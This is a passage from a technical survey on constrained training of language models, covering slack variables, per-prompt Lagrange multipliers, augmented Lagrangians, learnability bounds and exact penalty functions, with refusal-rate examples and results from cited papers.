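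Across many prompts, the inequality limits only the average multiplier, so a rare prompt can still have a very large one. With infinitely many constraints, the optimal weight may even be concentrated on a single prompt of probability zero, which no ordinary function λ(x) can represent. Boero and colleagues show that once the theory allows such weight, strict feasibility can replace the assumption that optimal multipliers exist.

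### Slack

A developer with thousands of constraints rarely knows in advance whether any policy meets them all. The classic remedy dates from work on classification. A support vector machine separates two classes of points by a flat boundary and requires each training point to lie on the correct side with a margin. If the classes overlap, no such boundary exists. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to this case. Their soft-margin version lets each point fall short by an amount uᵢ ≥ 0, the slack, and charges for it:

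minimize ½‖θ‖² + γ·Σᵢ uᵢ subject to 1 − yᵢ·θᵀxᵢ ≤ uᵢ,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class and γ is the price. Large enough slack satisfies any constraint, so the problem always has a solution. The refusal example obeys the same geometry as the hard-margin machine, in which two points of opposite classes at a distance δ require weights of length at least 2/δ.

For a policy, the relaxed problem is

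maximize over θ and u ≥ 0: F(θ) − E_x[ h(u(x)) ] subject to g(x, θ) ≤ u(x) for every x,

where h is the price of slack. Solvers for convex problems often use slack temporarily to find a feasible starting point and then drive it to zero. *Resilient Control* (2020) instead keeps it in the final solution, for systems that have to go on operating when a disturbance makes the original requirements too strict.

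*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) shows how much to relax each of several average constraints. Loosening a constraint by a slack u improves the objective but increases a penalty h(u), and the best relaxation is the point where the two rates are equal. The multiplier λ is the rate at which the objective improves, so h′(u) = λ when the slack is positive. An easy constraint has a small multiplier and is hardly relaxed. A barely feasible one has a large multiplier and is relaxed substantially, and an impossible one is relaxed until it becomes feasible. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, searching for the policy and the constraint levels together.

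Slack also removes the need for Slater's condition, because any policy can meet the relaxed constraints with a margin if u is large enough. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem on a finite training set has no duality gap under an augmented Lagrangian. They assume that the set of weights is closed and bounded, the losses are continuous and the objective cannot improve without limit, but they do not assume that a strictly feasible policy exists.

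### Linear and quadratic prices

With a linear penalty h(u) = γu, each unit of slack adds the same penalty, γ. A constraint whose multiplier would be below γ is enforced in full, and one that would need a larger multiplier is relaxed until its multiplier equals γ. Boero and colleagues prove that capping the multipliers at γ gives exactly the dual of this relaxed problem, so training code can clip the multipliers without computing the slack. In their example, a polynomial must pass within a set distance of noisy samples from a sine wave. A cap of 1.3 relaxed the limit at a small fraction of the samples, and the resulting curve was smoother and fitted the underlying wave better. A linear penalty on slack is also equivalent to penalizing the hinge of the constraint violation, which connects it to exact penalties.

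A quadratic penalty h(u) = (κ/2)·u² is tiny for the first bit of slack and adds more for each further bit. The slack is then λ(x)/κ, so every constraint with a positive multiplier relaxes a little, and relaxing any constraint very far incurs a large penalty.

The two hard prompts from the start of this section show the difference. The reference model for the first prompt refuses half the time, and the one for the second refuses once in a thousand times. The limit is 0.1 for both, and the policy is unrestricted.

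| Price of slack | Multiplier, 1 in 2 / 1 in 1,000 | Expected cost, 1 in 2 / 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| no slack allowed | 3.20 / 10.10 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| linear, 5u | 3.20 / 5.00 | 0.10 / 0.95 |
| quadratic, 25u² | 2.70 / 8.86 | 0.15 / 0.28 |

With the linear penalty, the policy still meets the first constraint but practically abandons the second. With the quadratic penalty, it violates both, but the worst violation is much smaller. If a few constraints come from wrong labels, the linear penalty is attractive because it drops them and keeps the rest. If the prompt whose constraint is hardest to satisfy is a real request for a weapon, the quadratic penalty does less damage, although an expected cost of 0.28 is still nearly three times the limit.

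### Feasible Learning

*Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) tests training with no objective, only the constraint that the loss on each training example be at most ε. Each example has its own multiplier, and the model takes gradient steps on the losses weighted by these multipliers. The resilient version adds a quadratic penalty (α/2)·u² on the slack u. This makes each multiplier decay a little at every update, so it stays finite even when its constraint can't be satisfied. Here α doesn't change the ideal solution, since there is no objective to trade against the slack, but it does change the course of training.

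On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, Feasible Learning applied one constraint to each of the 50,000 training images. Ordinary training on the average loss reached a test accuracy of 93.2 percent, with a largest test loss of 12.8. Feasible Learning with ε = 0 reached 92.7 percent, but its largest test loss was higher, at 15.5. The resilient version, which relaxes the constraints, reached 92.8 percent with α = 0.001 and lowered the largest test loss to 7.2.

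The researchers also trained a network to estimate ages from 4,438 photographs in the UTKFace dataset. Some photographs appear twice with different ages, so zero error on every example is impossible. Feasible Learning ended with an average squared training error of 0.083 and a largest error of 0.87, compared with 0.026 and 0.37 for ordinary training. The resilient version with α = 0.001 did better than both, with 0.006 and 0.30. On test photographs, it had a lower average error than ordinary training (0.38 compared with 0.42) but a slightly higher largest error (11.4 compared with 11.1).

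These results depend on tuning and vary between runs. With α = 0.0001, the largest training error of the resilient version rose to 2.58. In a second comparison at the same limit, Feasible Learning had an average training error of 0.026 and ordinary training had 0.060, the reverse of their order in the first comparison. The experiment supports using slack when constraints contradict each other, but it doesn't settle how badly training performs when the constraints aren't relaxed.

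Ramirez and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and the smaller Zephyr-3B by direct preference optimization on 12,859 training pairs, with a limit on the loss for each pair. The loss is the negative natural log of the probability that the model's implied ranking gives to the preferred response.

| Model and method | Average loss, training / test | Largest loss, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 0.387 / 0.395 | 3.769 / 3.395 |
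| Llama, resilient | 0.401 / 0.424 | 2.843 / 2.693 |
| Zephyr, ordinary | 0.269 / 0.402 | 3.354 / 7.423 |
| Zephyr, resilient | 0.321 / 0.457 | 1.368 / 5.350 |

Both models did slightly worse on average but better in the worst case, on test pairs as well as training pairs. They were still badly wrong on the worst test pair. Llama's probability for the preferred response on that pair rose from 3.4 to 6.8 percent, where 50 percent would be chance. The researchers didn't try different values of α on these models because fine-tuning takes so many resources. The constraints also concern preferences in general, so the results are only weak evidence about harmful requests.

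### Whether slack gives way in the wrong place

Slack relaxes the hardest constraints most, which is the obvious objection to using it in safety training. *Resilient Constrained Learning* presents this as the purpose of the method, and it makes sense for the paper's applications. If a classifier does much worse when it has to ignore the rotation of an image, then rotation probably carries information and the requirement was too strict. But a safety constraint can be hard to meet because it is needed. In the table of multipliers, the second prompt needs a large multiplier because the reference model almost always complies with that prompt, which is also why the developer wants a constraint there.

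The reply is that an infeasible problem forces some constraints to be violated in any case, and the slacks show the developer which requirements the model could not reconcile. Without slack, a multiplier can grow without limit and destabilize training on every prompt. The UTKFace experiment gives some support for using slacks this way. Among the training photographs with the 20 largest multipliers, Ramirez and colleagues found an unusually old person, a blurred image and a repeated subject with conflicting ages. The final error on these photographs was low, so a search for high losses would have missed them. A similar list for a safety dataset could include wrong labels, cost model errors and pairs of look-alike prompts, as well as dangerous requests that the model has not yet learned to refuse.

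Inspection can't be automated, because either a wrong label or a dangerous request can produce a large slack. But the developer can decide beforehand which constraints may be relaxed by setting different slack penalties for different prompts. In the look-alike example with a maximum gap of 5, if slack is forbidden on the harmful prompt and allowed on the benign one, the model still refuses the harmful prompt 99 percent of the time and refuses the benign one 40 percent of the time.

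## Theory of one multiplier per prompt

Even when some policy meets every constraint, training still has to find it. Giving each prompt its own multiplier works well when the policy is unrestricted. If the policy is a network, however, the multiplier form can have a different solution from the constrained problem. Training on a finite sample of prompts also leaves some uncertainty about the other prompts.

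### The multiplier as a function of the prompt

Let F(θ) be the objective, the reward minus the KL penalty. With N prompts and a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each, the Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = F(θ) − (1/N)·Σᵢ λᵢ·g(xᵢ, θ).

If the whole distribution D takes the place of the list, the sum becomes an average and the multipliers become a function of the prompt:

L(θ, λ) = F(θ) − E_x[ λ(x)·g(x, θ) ].

The usual method for an average constraint is the special case in which λ(x) is the same for every prompt.

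For a given λ, let d(λ) be the largest value of L over all weights. A policy that meets every constraint has g ≤ 0 on every prompt, so its Lagrangian is at least F(θ). It follows that d(λ) is never below the best constrained value, and the dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. Because d is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ, it is convex even when the network is not. Its slope at a prompt x is −g(x, θ), times the probability of x, so the way down is

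λ(x) ← max( 0, λ(x) + η·g(x, θ) ),

where η is a step size. Papers that minimize a loss have the signs the other way round and call this update dual ascent.

In the example with easy and hard prompts, the limit is 0.1, η is 1, and all multipliers start at zero. The easy prompts are already under the limit, so their multipliers stay at zero. On a hard prompt, the policy initially complies 73 percent of the time. The violation is therefore 0.63, and the first update raises the multiplier to 0.63. If training finds the best policy after each update, the next two values are 1.12 and 1.49. After ten updates the multiplier is 2.59 and compliance is 17 percent. They converge to 3.20 and 10 percent.

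### The dual measure and the multiplier density

The Lagrangian depends on λ(x) only through the product of λ(x) and the probability of x. This product is the dual measure, which gives the total weight on each prompt. The multiplier λ(x) is the density of that measure, or the weight on a prompt divided by the prompt's probability.

For a free policy, the density doesn't depend on how rare a prompt is. Hard prompts need a multiplier of 3.20 whether they make up 10 percent of the distribution or 1 percent, because the reward at stake on them shrinks in proportion to their share. Rarity does matter when prompts share weights. Suppose the policy must use the same probability t of answering in full on all prompts, with the objective 2t − t² from the first section, but the limit t ≤ 0.5 applies only to one prompt with probability p. The Lagrangian is then 2t − t² − pλ(t − 0.5), and keeping t at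 0.5 requires pλ = 1. The multiplier's weight pλ is therefore 1 for any p, while its density λ is 1/p, or 1,000 for a prompt that occurs once in a thousand times.

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues use this ratio to explain why some constraints are hard to learn from data. They prove that relaxing each limit by u(x) improves the optimal dual value by at most the total, over all prompts, of u(x) times the weight on x. Leaving a prompt out of the training set in effect relaxes that prompt's constraint completely. The weight therefore indicates how much a missing prompt can matter, and the distribution D determines how likely it is to be missing. The ratio is largest for prompts that matter a great deal and are rarely sampled.

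### Why a network can break the method

Suppose the objective is t² instead of 2t − t², with the limit t ≤ 0.5 as before. This curve bends upward, as the objective of a network can when its weights vary. The best permitted value is 0.25, at t = 0.5. But the Lagrangian t² − λ(t − 0.5) is largest at an end of the range, at t = 1 when λ is below 1 and at t = 0 when λ is above 1. When dual ascent raises λ past 1, the policy jumps from always answering to always refusing. λ then falls back below 1, and the policy returns to always answering.

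The lowest value of d is 0.5, at λ = 1, so the duality gap is 0.25. A coin flip between the two extreme policies would achieve 0.5 with an average cost exactly at the limit. The multiplier form solves the problem for such mixtures, but the developer wants to deploy one network.

### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian, which the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar studied for non-convex problems in 1974, adds a quadratic penalty:

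L_A(θ, λ) = F(θ) − E_x[ α·max( 0, g(x, θ) + λ(x)/(2α) )² − λ(x)²/(4α) ].

Here α > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. If g is at least −λ/(2α), the bracket equals λg + αg², the old term plus a quadratic one. If the policy meets the constraint by a wider margin than that, the bracket is constant, so extra caution does not reduce the penalty further.

With α = 2 and λ = 1, the augmented Lagrangian of the t² example has its only peak at t = 0.5, where its value is 0.25, so the gap has closed. Any α above 1 has the same effect, while below 1 the maximum is again at the two extremes. Starting from λ = 0 with a step size of 1, the policy moves through t = 1, 0.75 and 0.625 toward 0.5, just as it did with the single-peaked objective.

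Hounie and colleagues apply this to language models with one multiplier per training example. Their update is

λᵢ ← λᵢ + η·max( g(xᵢ, θ), −λᵢ/(2α) ),

so a violation raises the multiplier by η·g, and a margin lowers it by a limited amount. When the weights take a gradient step, the constraint on prompt i counts with the weight max(0, λᵢ + 2α·g). The first term reflects past violations and the second responds at once to the present one, which damps the circling. The predictive update of Li and colleagues has a similar effect. Apart from the floor at zero, its steps add up to the sum of all past violations plus one extra copy of the latest.

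Hounie and colleagues show that training code can handle the quadratic penalty on slack without computing the slack. It can instead multiply both λ and α by β/(α + β), where β is the weight of that penalty, and add a quadratic penalty on the multipliers to the dual problem.

### Conditions for convergence

*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) contains the main theorems on this method for machine learning. They cover a fixed number m of average constraints on a network.

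To close the duality gap, the theory requires an objective that cannot improve without limit, a closed set of permitted weights, and losses that are bounded and vary continuously with the weights. The weights that are nearly feasible and have a good objective value must also form a closed and bounded set. A language model with unrestricted weights fails this last condition because its attention layers multiply two sets of weights together. Scaling one set up and the other down by the same factor leaves every output unchanged, so the weights can grow without limit. Capping the size of the weights fixes this.

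Even without a gap, the best multipliers may exist only as a limit that no finite values reach. *AL-CoLe* rules this out with three more conditions:

- The objective and the constraints are twice continuously differentiable in the weights.
- At the solution, the gradients of the constraints that are exactly at their limits are linearly independent.
- At the solution, the Lagrangian curves strictly downward (for a maximization) in every direction that respects those constraints to first order.

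Two copies of the same prompt violate the independence condition because they have the same gradient, but a developer can delete one. The curvature condition is harder to meet because the Lagrangian is flat in the direction that rescales the attention weights. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary language model as it stands. Finite optimal multipliers may still exist, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

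The convergence theorem assumes that the multipliers approach the dual optimum and that the error in each round of training shrinks to zero. The weights then become feasible in the limit, and if the multipliers also stay bounded, the objective approaches its constrained optimum. Unlike the theorems about averages over training, this one applies to the latest policy. The assumption about training error is its weak point, because each round has to end near the global optimum of L_A, and nobody can check that for a large network. Hounie and colleagues take only a few gradient steps between multiplier updates.

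*AL-CoLe* multiplies α by a constant factor at regular intervals. Hounie and colleagues keep it fixed, because if some α permits an optimal solution of the dual problem, every larger α does too. They don't know in advance how large α must be, but found that their results depended little on its value.

*AL-CoLe* reports an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, that required predictions to change little when a protected attribute changed. Under the ordinary Lagrangian, the multipliers oscillated, especially for the harder constraints. They changed more smoothly under the augmented Lagrangian, and the final model was slightly more accurate. The share of predictions that changed with the defendant's gender fell from 7.6 to 1.5 percent. Choosing at random among the ordinary method's models from different rounds worked about as well, but a developer would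 have to store and deploy all of them.

These results don't extend directly to one constraint per prompt. If ζ is the largest sampling error in any of the averages, the paper's bound on the error in the objective is

(2 + Δ_λ)·ζ + Δ_α·m·ζ²,

where Δ_λ is the sum of the multipliers and Δ_α is the penalty strength. With ζ = 0.01, the factor m·ζ² is 0.001 for ten constraints and 1 for ten thousand. The bound can also fail with probability (2m + 1)δ, which means nothing once m is large enough to push it past 1.

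### Learning from a sample of prompts

*Everywhere Learning* deals with a constraint on almost every prompt by treating the multiplier as a function. Its definition of learnability extends the "probably approximately correct" framework of learning theory. A class of models is learnable if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every distribution, a large enough sample allows some procedure to return a model that meets two requirements with probability at least 1 − δ:

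- The objective is within ε of the constrained optimum, in either direction.
- The constraint holds with probability at least 1 − ε on a new prompt.

The second requirement is a chance constraint. The original problem permits violations only on a set of probability zero, but a policy learned from a sample may violate its limit on a share ε of prompts, by any amount. The proof shows that if a policy meets the constraint on all sampled prompts, its violation rate on new prompts is at most ζ_I, the largest difference between the sampled and true violation rates for any model in the class.

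The objective is harder to control, and Boero and colleagues approach it through the dual problem. Let ζ₀ and ζ be the largest sampling errors of the objective and the constraint over all models in the class, and let γ be the largest value of the optimal multiplier density. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the optimal dual value on the sample differs from the true one by at most

2ζ₀ + γζ.

The proof of one direction uses the values of the optimal multiplier function at the sampled prompts. Multiplying the constraint by a function that never exceeds γ enlarges its sampling error by at most a factor of γ, so the sampled and true Lagrangians differ by at most ζ₀ + γζ for all models at once. For the other direction, the proof replaces each sampled multiplier with a narrow spike around its prompt, which adds only the error ζ₀ of the objective.

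Whether the bound is useful depends on the size of γ. Part of ζ depends on how well the models could fit random signs attached to the prompts, and this part is large for a network that can memorize its training set. The other part is 0.014 for losses between 0 and 1, a sample of 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05. It adds 0.043 to the error when γ = 3.2, but 14 when γ = 1,000, which makes the bound useless. Since this part shrinks as 1/√N, if γ is ten times larger, keeping the same contribution to the error takes a hundred times as many prompts. Capping the multipliers keeps γ small but relaxes the hardest constraints.

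### A one-variable example

The density can also be infinite. Boero and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has a single variable θ and a constraint for each number x between 0 and 1:

minimize (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x in [0, 1].

If x can be arbitrarily close to 0, then θ cannot be positive. The solution is θ = 0, and the objective is 1.

To find the multipliers, let m be their total weight and x̄ the average position of that weight. The Lagrangian is (θ − 1)² + m(θ − x̄). It is smallest at θ = 1 − m/2, where it equals m − m²/4 − m·x̄. The dual problem maximizes this value, which gives x̄ = 0 and m = 2. All the weight is then on the single point x = 0, which has probability zero under any continuous distribution.

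A developer with N samples can only enforce θ ≤ x₁, where x₁ is the smallest sample. The sampled solution is θ = x₁, and its objective (1 − x₁)² is too low by 2x₁ − x₁². If the Lagrangian averages the constraint terms over the samples, the smallest sample has multiplier 2N(1 − x₁) and all the others have multiplier zero. With a thousand samples from a uniform distribution, the smallest sample's multiplier is nearly 2,000.

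How quickly the error shrinks depends on how often small values of x occur. The table compares a uniform distribution with one in which the probability of a value below x is e^(1 − 1/x), which makes small values extremely rare. In the table, x₁ is the point below which one sample in N falls.

| Samples | Smallest x, uniform | Error in objective, uniform | Smallest x, rare | Error in objective, rare |
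|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.126 | 0.237 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.067 | 0.130 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000001 | 0.000000002 | 0.046 | 0.090 |

The error shrinks as 1/N in the uniform case but only as 1/log N in the rare case. Other distributions make it shrink even more slowly, so no sample size is enough for all of them. The ordinary sampling errors cause no problem here, because the objective doesn't depend on x and the average of θ − x converges at the usual rate of 1/√N.

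The solution violates about 1/N of the constraints in both cases. With a billion samples, the probability that a new x violates the constraint is about one in a billion under either distribution, but the worst violation in the rare case is 0.046. A policy can therefore satisfy a very strict chance constraint and still be well over the limit at the hardest point.

### Two definitions of success

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) had earlier reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*. They proved that any class of models that is learnable without constraints is also learnable with them, including constraints on almost every example. The required sample size is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. Halving ε, the permitted share of violations, takes four times as many examples. With d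 at one million and ε at 0.01, training would take about ten billion examples, times a constant.

The two papers are consistent because they define success differently. Chamon and Ribeiro require only that the objective be no more than ε worse than the constrained optimum. In the one-variable example, every sampled solution passes this test because it breaks constraints that the sample missed, which makes its objective better than the constrained optimum. The two-sided definition counts that improvement as an error.

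Which definition is better depends on its use. A developer who wants a helpful model with few violations loses nothing if the objective on a sample is better than any policy could achieve under all the constraints. But if it is much better, the constraints missing from the sample would have changed the policy a great deal, which the one-sided definition ignores.

Chamon and Ribeiro also gave the basic algorithm with a separate multiplier for each example. In a test on census data, a small network had to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When the network was trained without constraints, changing the person's gender changed about 8 percent of its predictions on test examples. With a constraint on every training example, less than 1 percent changed. This resembles the theoretical guarantee, which covers nearly all new examples.

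### The extra error for networks

If the class of models and the constraint are convex and the objective is strongly convex, the bound on the dual value carries over to the model itself. The objective of the sampled solution is then within 3ζ₀ + γζ of the true constrained optimum. For networks, Boero and colleagues add a bound on the duality gap:

Δ_gap = M·ν·E_x[ λ′(x) ] + M·ν₀.

M limits how fast the losses change with the model's output. The errors ν and ν₀ measure how closely one network can imitate a mixture of several. ν is the largest difference over almost all prompts, and ν₀ is the average difference. The function λ′ is the optimal multiplier after tightening every limit by Mν. If M is 1, both errors are 0.01 and λ′ averages 0.3, the extra term is 0.013. A richer network can reduce this term, but more data doesn't. The KL penalty's slope is unbounded near zero probability, so the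 penalty satisfies the condition on M only if the policy keeps its probabilities away from zero.

This result applies to a developer who solves the sampled constrained problem itself. The paper has a weaker result for algorithms with multipliers, which solve the dual problem. At least one policy that maximizes the sampled Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers meets all the sampled constraints and is nearly optimal, but this may not hold for other maximizers. In the t² example at λ = 1, always refusing and always answering have the same Lagrangian, so the algorithm may return either. Always refusing meets the limit, while always answering exceeds it by 0.5.

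The error bound for the good maximizer contains the larger of Δ_gap and

Δ_slack = −(1/N)·Σᵢ λᵢ·g(xᵢ, θ).

The theory doesn't bound Δ_slack, but a developer can compute it after training. It is large when a policy has wide margins on constraints with large multipliers. It is 0.5 for the policy that always refuses.

With several constraints, every maximizer of the Lagrangian may violate at least one of them. Suppose two prompts are equally common and a network can answer either one but not both, or refuse both. Answering has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.5, while refusing has a reward of 0 and a margin of 0.5. Multipliers of 0.5 on both prompts are optimal. The Lagrangian is then 0.5 for each policy that answers one prompt and 0.25 for refusing both, which is the only feasible policy. Both maximizers therefore violate a constraint. The paper's proof misses such cases because it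 calculates the slope of the dual function with all margins set to zero. In the true slope, one maximizer's violation can cancel another's margin. Refusing both prompts does maximize the augmented Lagrangian when α is above 4 and both multipliers are zero.

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) study this obstacle in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*. They point out that without convexity, the dual solution determines only an average of constraint values over several near-optimal models, not the values for any single model. They define a "closure-realization gap" as the distance between the slopes of the dual function at its optimum and the constraint values that optimal models attain. If the gap is zero, a dual method can learn a feasible and optimal model exactly, given a further condition on how its solutions behave as the sample grows. If the gap is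 not zero, it remains as an error that no amount of data removes. The gap is zero if the dual function has a single slope at its optimum. The t² example does not meet this condition, because the slope of d jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 at λ = 1.

Their results concern kernel methods, which are flexible models with a well-understood complexity, and they let the model grow with the sample. The duality argument also assumes that no single input has positive probability, which is false for text prompts because any string that can occur has positive probability. Rahimi and colleagues also prove that for their model class no sample size works for all distributions, even without constraints. They consider the augmented Lagrangian a less attractive remedy because it requires second-order conditions and tuning α.

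### Stored multipliers in practice

Storing the multipliers takes little memory, since each training prompt adds only one number. But a stored multiplier changes only when its prompt comes up again, and fine-tuning often passes over the data just a few times. In the two-group example, three updates with a step size of 1 raise the multiplier of a hard prompt to 1.49, less than half the required value, and the policy still complies 38 percent of the time.

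Larger steps overshoot. With a step size of 10, the first update raises the multiplier to 6.3, and the policy complies with only 0.5 percent of hard requests. The quadratic penalty helps because it acts before the multiplier grows. With α = 5 and the same step size, compliance is 29 percent before the first update and 11 percent after the third. These figures assume that training finds the best policy after every update, so real runs are likely to be slower.

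Estimating the cost from the model's own sampled responses adds noise. If the policy complies with a hard request 10 percent of the time, a sample of eight responses contains no harmful ones 43 percent of the time, and otherwise its average cost is at least 0.125. A single multiplier averages these errors over the batch of prompts, but with one multiplier per prompt, each update is subject to the full error for its prompt. Squaring a noisy estimate also adds its variance to the expected penalty, so the quadratic term penalizes a policy even when it is exactly at the limit. The supervised constraints of Hounie and colleagues avoid both problems because they need no sampled responses.

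If training uses a stream of new prompts, such as live user requests, stored multipliers do not help, because each prompt starts with a multiplier of zero, receives one update and never appears again. The augmented Lagrangian then reduces to the fixed penalty α·max(0, g)². With α = 5, this penalty leaves compliance on hard prompts at 29 percent, almost three times the limit.

Such a stream would need a learned multiplier function, for example a second network that takes the prompt as input and predicts λ(x). The update would raise the network's output on prompts where the policy violates the limit. A new paraphrase of a known dangerous request would then start with a suitable multiplier. But the optimal function can be zero on one prompt and 1,000 on another that differs by a single word. A network that smooths over this difference puts too little weight on the dangerous prompt and too much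 on the harmless one. If it can't distinguish the two groups in the example, it gives both the same multiplier, and the result is again 1.53 for everyone.

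## Theory of exact penalties

A stored multiplier needs several visits to a prompt before it is large enough to enforce the constraint. The developer fixes an exact penalty's weight in advance, so it applies in full to every violated constraint immediately. On a stream of new prompts, the fixed quadratic penalty in the last example left compliance on hard prompts at 29 percent. With an unrestricted policy, a hinge penalty with any weight above 3.20 lowers compliance to exactly the 10 percent limit.

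### Why a hinge can be exact and a square cannot

Take the earlier objective 2t − t², where t is the probability of a full answer and the limit is t ≤ 0.5. With a hinge penalty of weight μ, training maximizes

2t − t² − μ·max(0, t − 0.5).

Just above the limit, increasing t improves the objective at a rate of about 1 and raises the penalty at a rate of μ. If μ is below 1, the improvement outweighs the penalty, and the best t is 1 − μ/2, which exceeds the limit. If μ is 1 or more, the best t is exactly the limit, 0.5. The threshold of 1 is the optimal multiplier from the first section.

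With the quadratic penalty α·max(0, t − 0.5)², the best t is 0.5 + 1/(2(1 + α)). This is 0.75 for α = 1, 0.55 for α = 9 and 0.505 for α = 99. No finite α removes the violation, because the penalty has zero slope at t = 0.5 while the objective is still improving there, so a small enough violation improves the objective by more than it adds in penalty.

Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, turn this into a general condition. They combine the violations of all constraints into one number v ≥ 0 with a norm, and use Q(v) as the penalty, where Q(0) = 0. Their theorems require Q to have a positive slope at zero, which rules out v² but allows v and v + v².

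The threshold for the penalty weight is also a norm of the optimal multipliers, dual to the norm that combines the violations. Suppose two constraints have multipliers 3 and 4, and Q(v) = v. The weight has to be at least 4, the larger multiplier, if the penalty adds up the violations, and at least 7, the sum of the multipliers, if it counts only the largest violation.

For nonconvex problems, the theorems concern local solutions and require a condition on the constraints. Pietrzykowski's 1969 result requires the gradients of all constraints at their limits to be linearly independent. Han and Mangasarian's result requires only a direction in which all the inequality constraints at their limits improve together. The constraints from two copies of the same prompt fail the first condition but can satisfy the second, because any change that makes one copy safer also makes the other safer. The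 constraints from a harmful prompt and a benign look-alike fail both conditions if every change that improves one constraint worsens the other by a proportional amount.

*An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) shows that a finite penalty weight suffices exactly when the problem is "calm" at the solution. Calmness means that loosening the constraints slightly improves the objective near the solution by at most a fixed multiple of the loosening. The problem isn't calm for the hard prompt with a limit of zero, because the rate of improvement there is infinite. A hinge penalty of weight 10 leaves compliance at 0.012 percent, and larger weights bring it closer to zero without reaching it.

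### Three penalties for many prompts

When prompts come from a distribution, the hinge can be applied to the average, to each prompt before averaging, or to the worst prompt. The resulting penalties look alike but enforce different limits. The last column gives the threshold for the two-group example, where 10 percent of prompts are hard and the limit is 0.1.

| Penalty | Limit it enforces | Weight needed | Two-group example |
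|---|---|---|---|
| μ·max(0, E_x[ g ]) | on the average | multiplier of the average constraint | 1.53 |
| μ·E_x[ max(0, g) ] | on almost every prompt | largest multiplier density | 3.20 |
| μ·max(0, max_x g) | on every prompt | total mass of the dual measure | 0.32 |

The last two thresholds follow from a short argument. Suppose that there is no duality gap and that optimal multipliers λ(x) exist. If F* is the best constrained value, every policy satisfies

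F* ≥ F(θ) − E_x[ λ(x)·g(x, θ) ] ≥ F(θ) − E_x[ λ(x)·max(0, g(x, θ)) ].

The second step removes the credit for safety margins. The final average is at most the largest λ(x) times the average hinge, and also at most the average λ(x) times the worst violation. So once the penalty weight reaches the matching threshold, no policy can score above F*, which the constrained solution attains with no penalty. Above the threshold, every infeasible policy scores strictly below F*. The same argument applies to the hinge of the average, with a single multiplier.

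The worst-prompt penalty needs the smallest weight here because it counts the full violation, whereas averaging multiplies the violation on hard prompts by their 10 percent share. If only 1 percent of prompts are hard, the worst-prompt threshold falls to 0.032, while the threshold for the averaged hinge stays at 3.20.

Shared model weights reverse the effect of rarity on the averaged hinge. In the earlier example, one value of t serves all prompts, and the limit applies to a single prompt with probability 0.001. The multiplier has density 1,000 and total mass 1, so the worst-prompt penalty is exact from weight 1, but the averaged hinge is exact only from weight 1,000. An averaged hinge of weight 100 leaves t at 0.95.

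A penalty on the hinge of the average can't protect the hard prompts at any weight. In the two-group example, weights of 1.53 and 1,000 give the same policy, which complies with 37 percent of hard requests. Pandit and colleagues use this penalty, and in their theorem the violation is at most ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. They compare the reward a policy can gain by violating the limit with the resulting penalty, so the argument works for rewards between 0 and R_max. If rewards can range from −R_max to R_max, the possible gain doubles, and so does the required weight.

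That bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, even though an exact penalty needs only a finite weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, as in the two-group example, the bound gives a weight of 100 to keep the violation below 0.01, although a weight of 1.53 already removes the violation. But a developer can compute the bound without knowing the optimal multiplier.

### When averaging removes the kink

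The one-variable problem, which minimizes (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x between 0 and 1, separates the last two penalties completely. For a positive θ the worst violation is at x = 0, where it equals θ. The worst-case penalty therefore gives

(θ − 1)² + μ·max(0, θ),

whose minimum is at θ = 1 − μ/2 for μ below 2 and at θ = 0 from μ = 2 upward. The threshold is the total mass of the dual measure, 2.

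If x is uniform, the average of max(0, θ − x) is θ²/2. Averaging has turned the hinge into a square. The penalized objective is (θ − 1)² + μθ²/2, with its minimum at

θ = 2/(2 + μ).

The threshold θ is positive for every finite penalty weight μ, and the solution violates the constraints for all x below θ. At μ = 18 it violates 10 percent of the constraints, and reducing that share to 1 percent requires μ = 198. The average violation at μ = 18 is only 0.005, a twentieth of the largest violation.

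Under the rarer distribution from the previous section, where a value below x has probability e^(1 − 1/x), bringing θ down to 0.1 requires a weight of about 14,600. Only 0.012 percent of constraints are then violated. The exact solution needs a total weight of 2 on the single point x = 0, but an averaged hinge can put weight only on sets of positive probability.

Conn and Gould (1987) address the same problem in classical semi-infinite programming. In *An Exact Penalty Function for Semi-Infinite Programming*, they point out that Pietrzykowski's 1970 penalty, which integrates the violations over the index set, is not exact. They divide the integral by the size of the violated region, so the penalty becomes the average violation among the violated constraints. In the uniform example that average is θ/2, which restores the kink, and the penalty is exact for weights of 4 or more.

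Their proof for convex problems requires the average violation to be at least a fixed fraction β of the worst one. For suitably shaped constraints on a convex region of dimension p, they show that β = p^p/(p + 1)^(p + 1) is enough. This fraction is 1/4 in one dimension and about 0.035 in ten. For the one-dimensional example, their general bound therefore gives a weight of 8, twice what is needed.

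Prompts have no such geometry, and dividing the total violation by the number of violated prompts can lower the penalty when new violations appear. Suppose a policy exceeds the limit on only one prompt in a batch, by 0.9. The average excess over violated prompts is then 0.9. If the policy also exceeds the limit by 0.01 on 99 other prompts, this average falls to 0.019, although no prompt has become safer.

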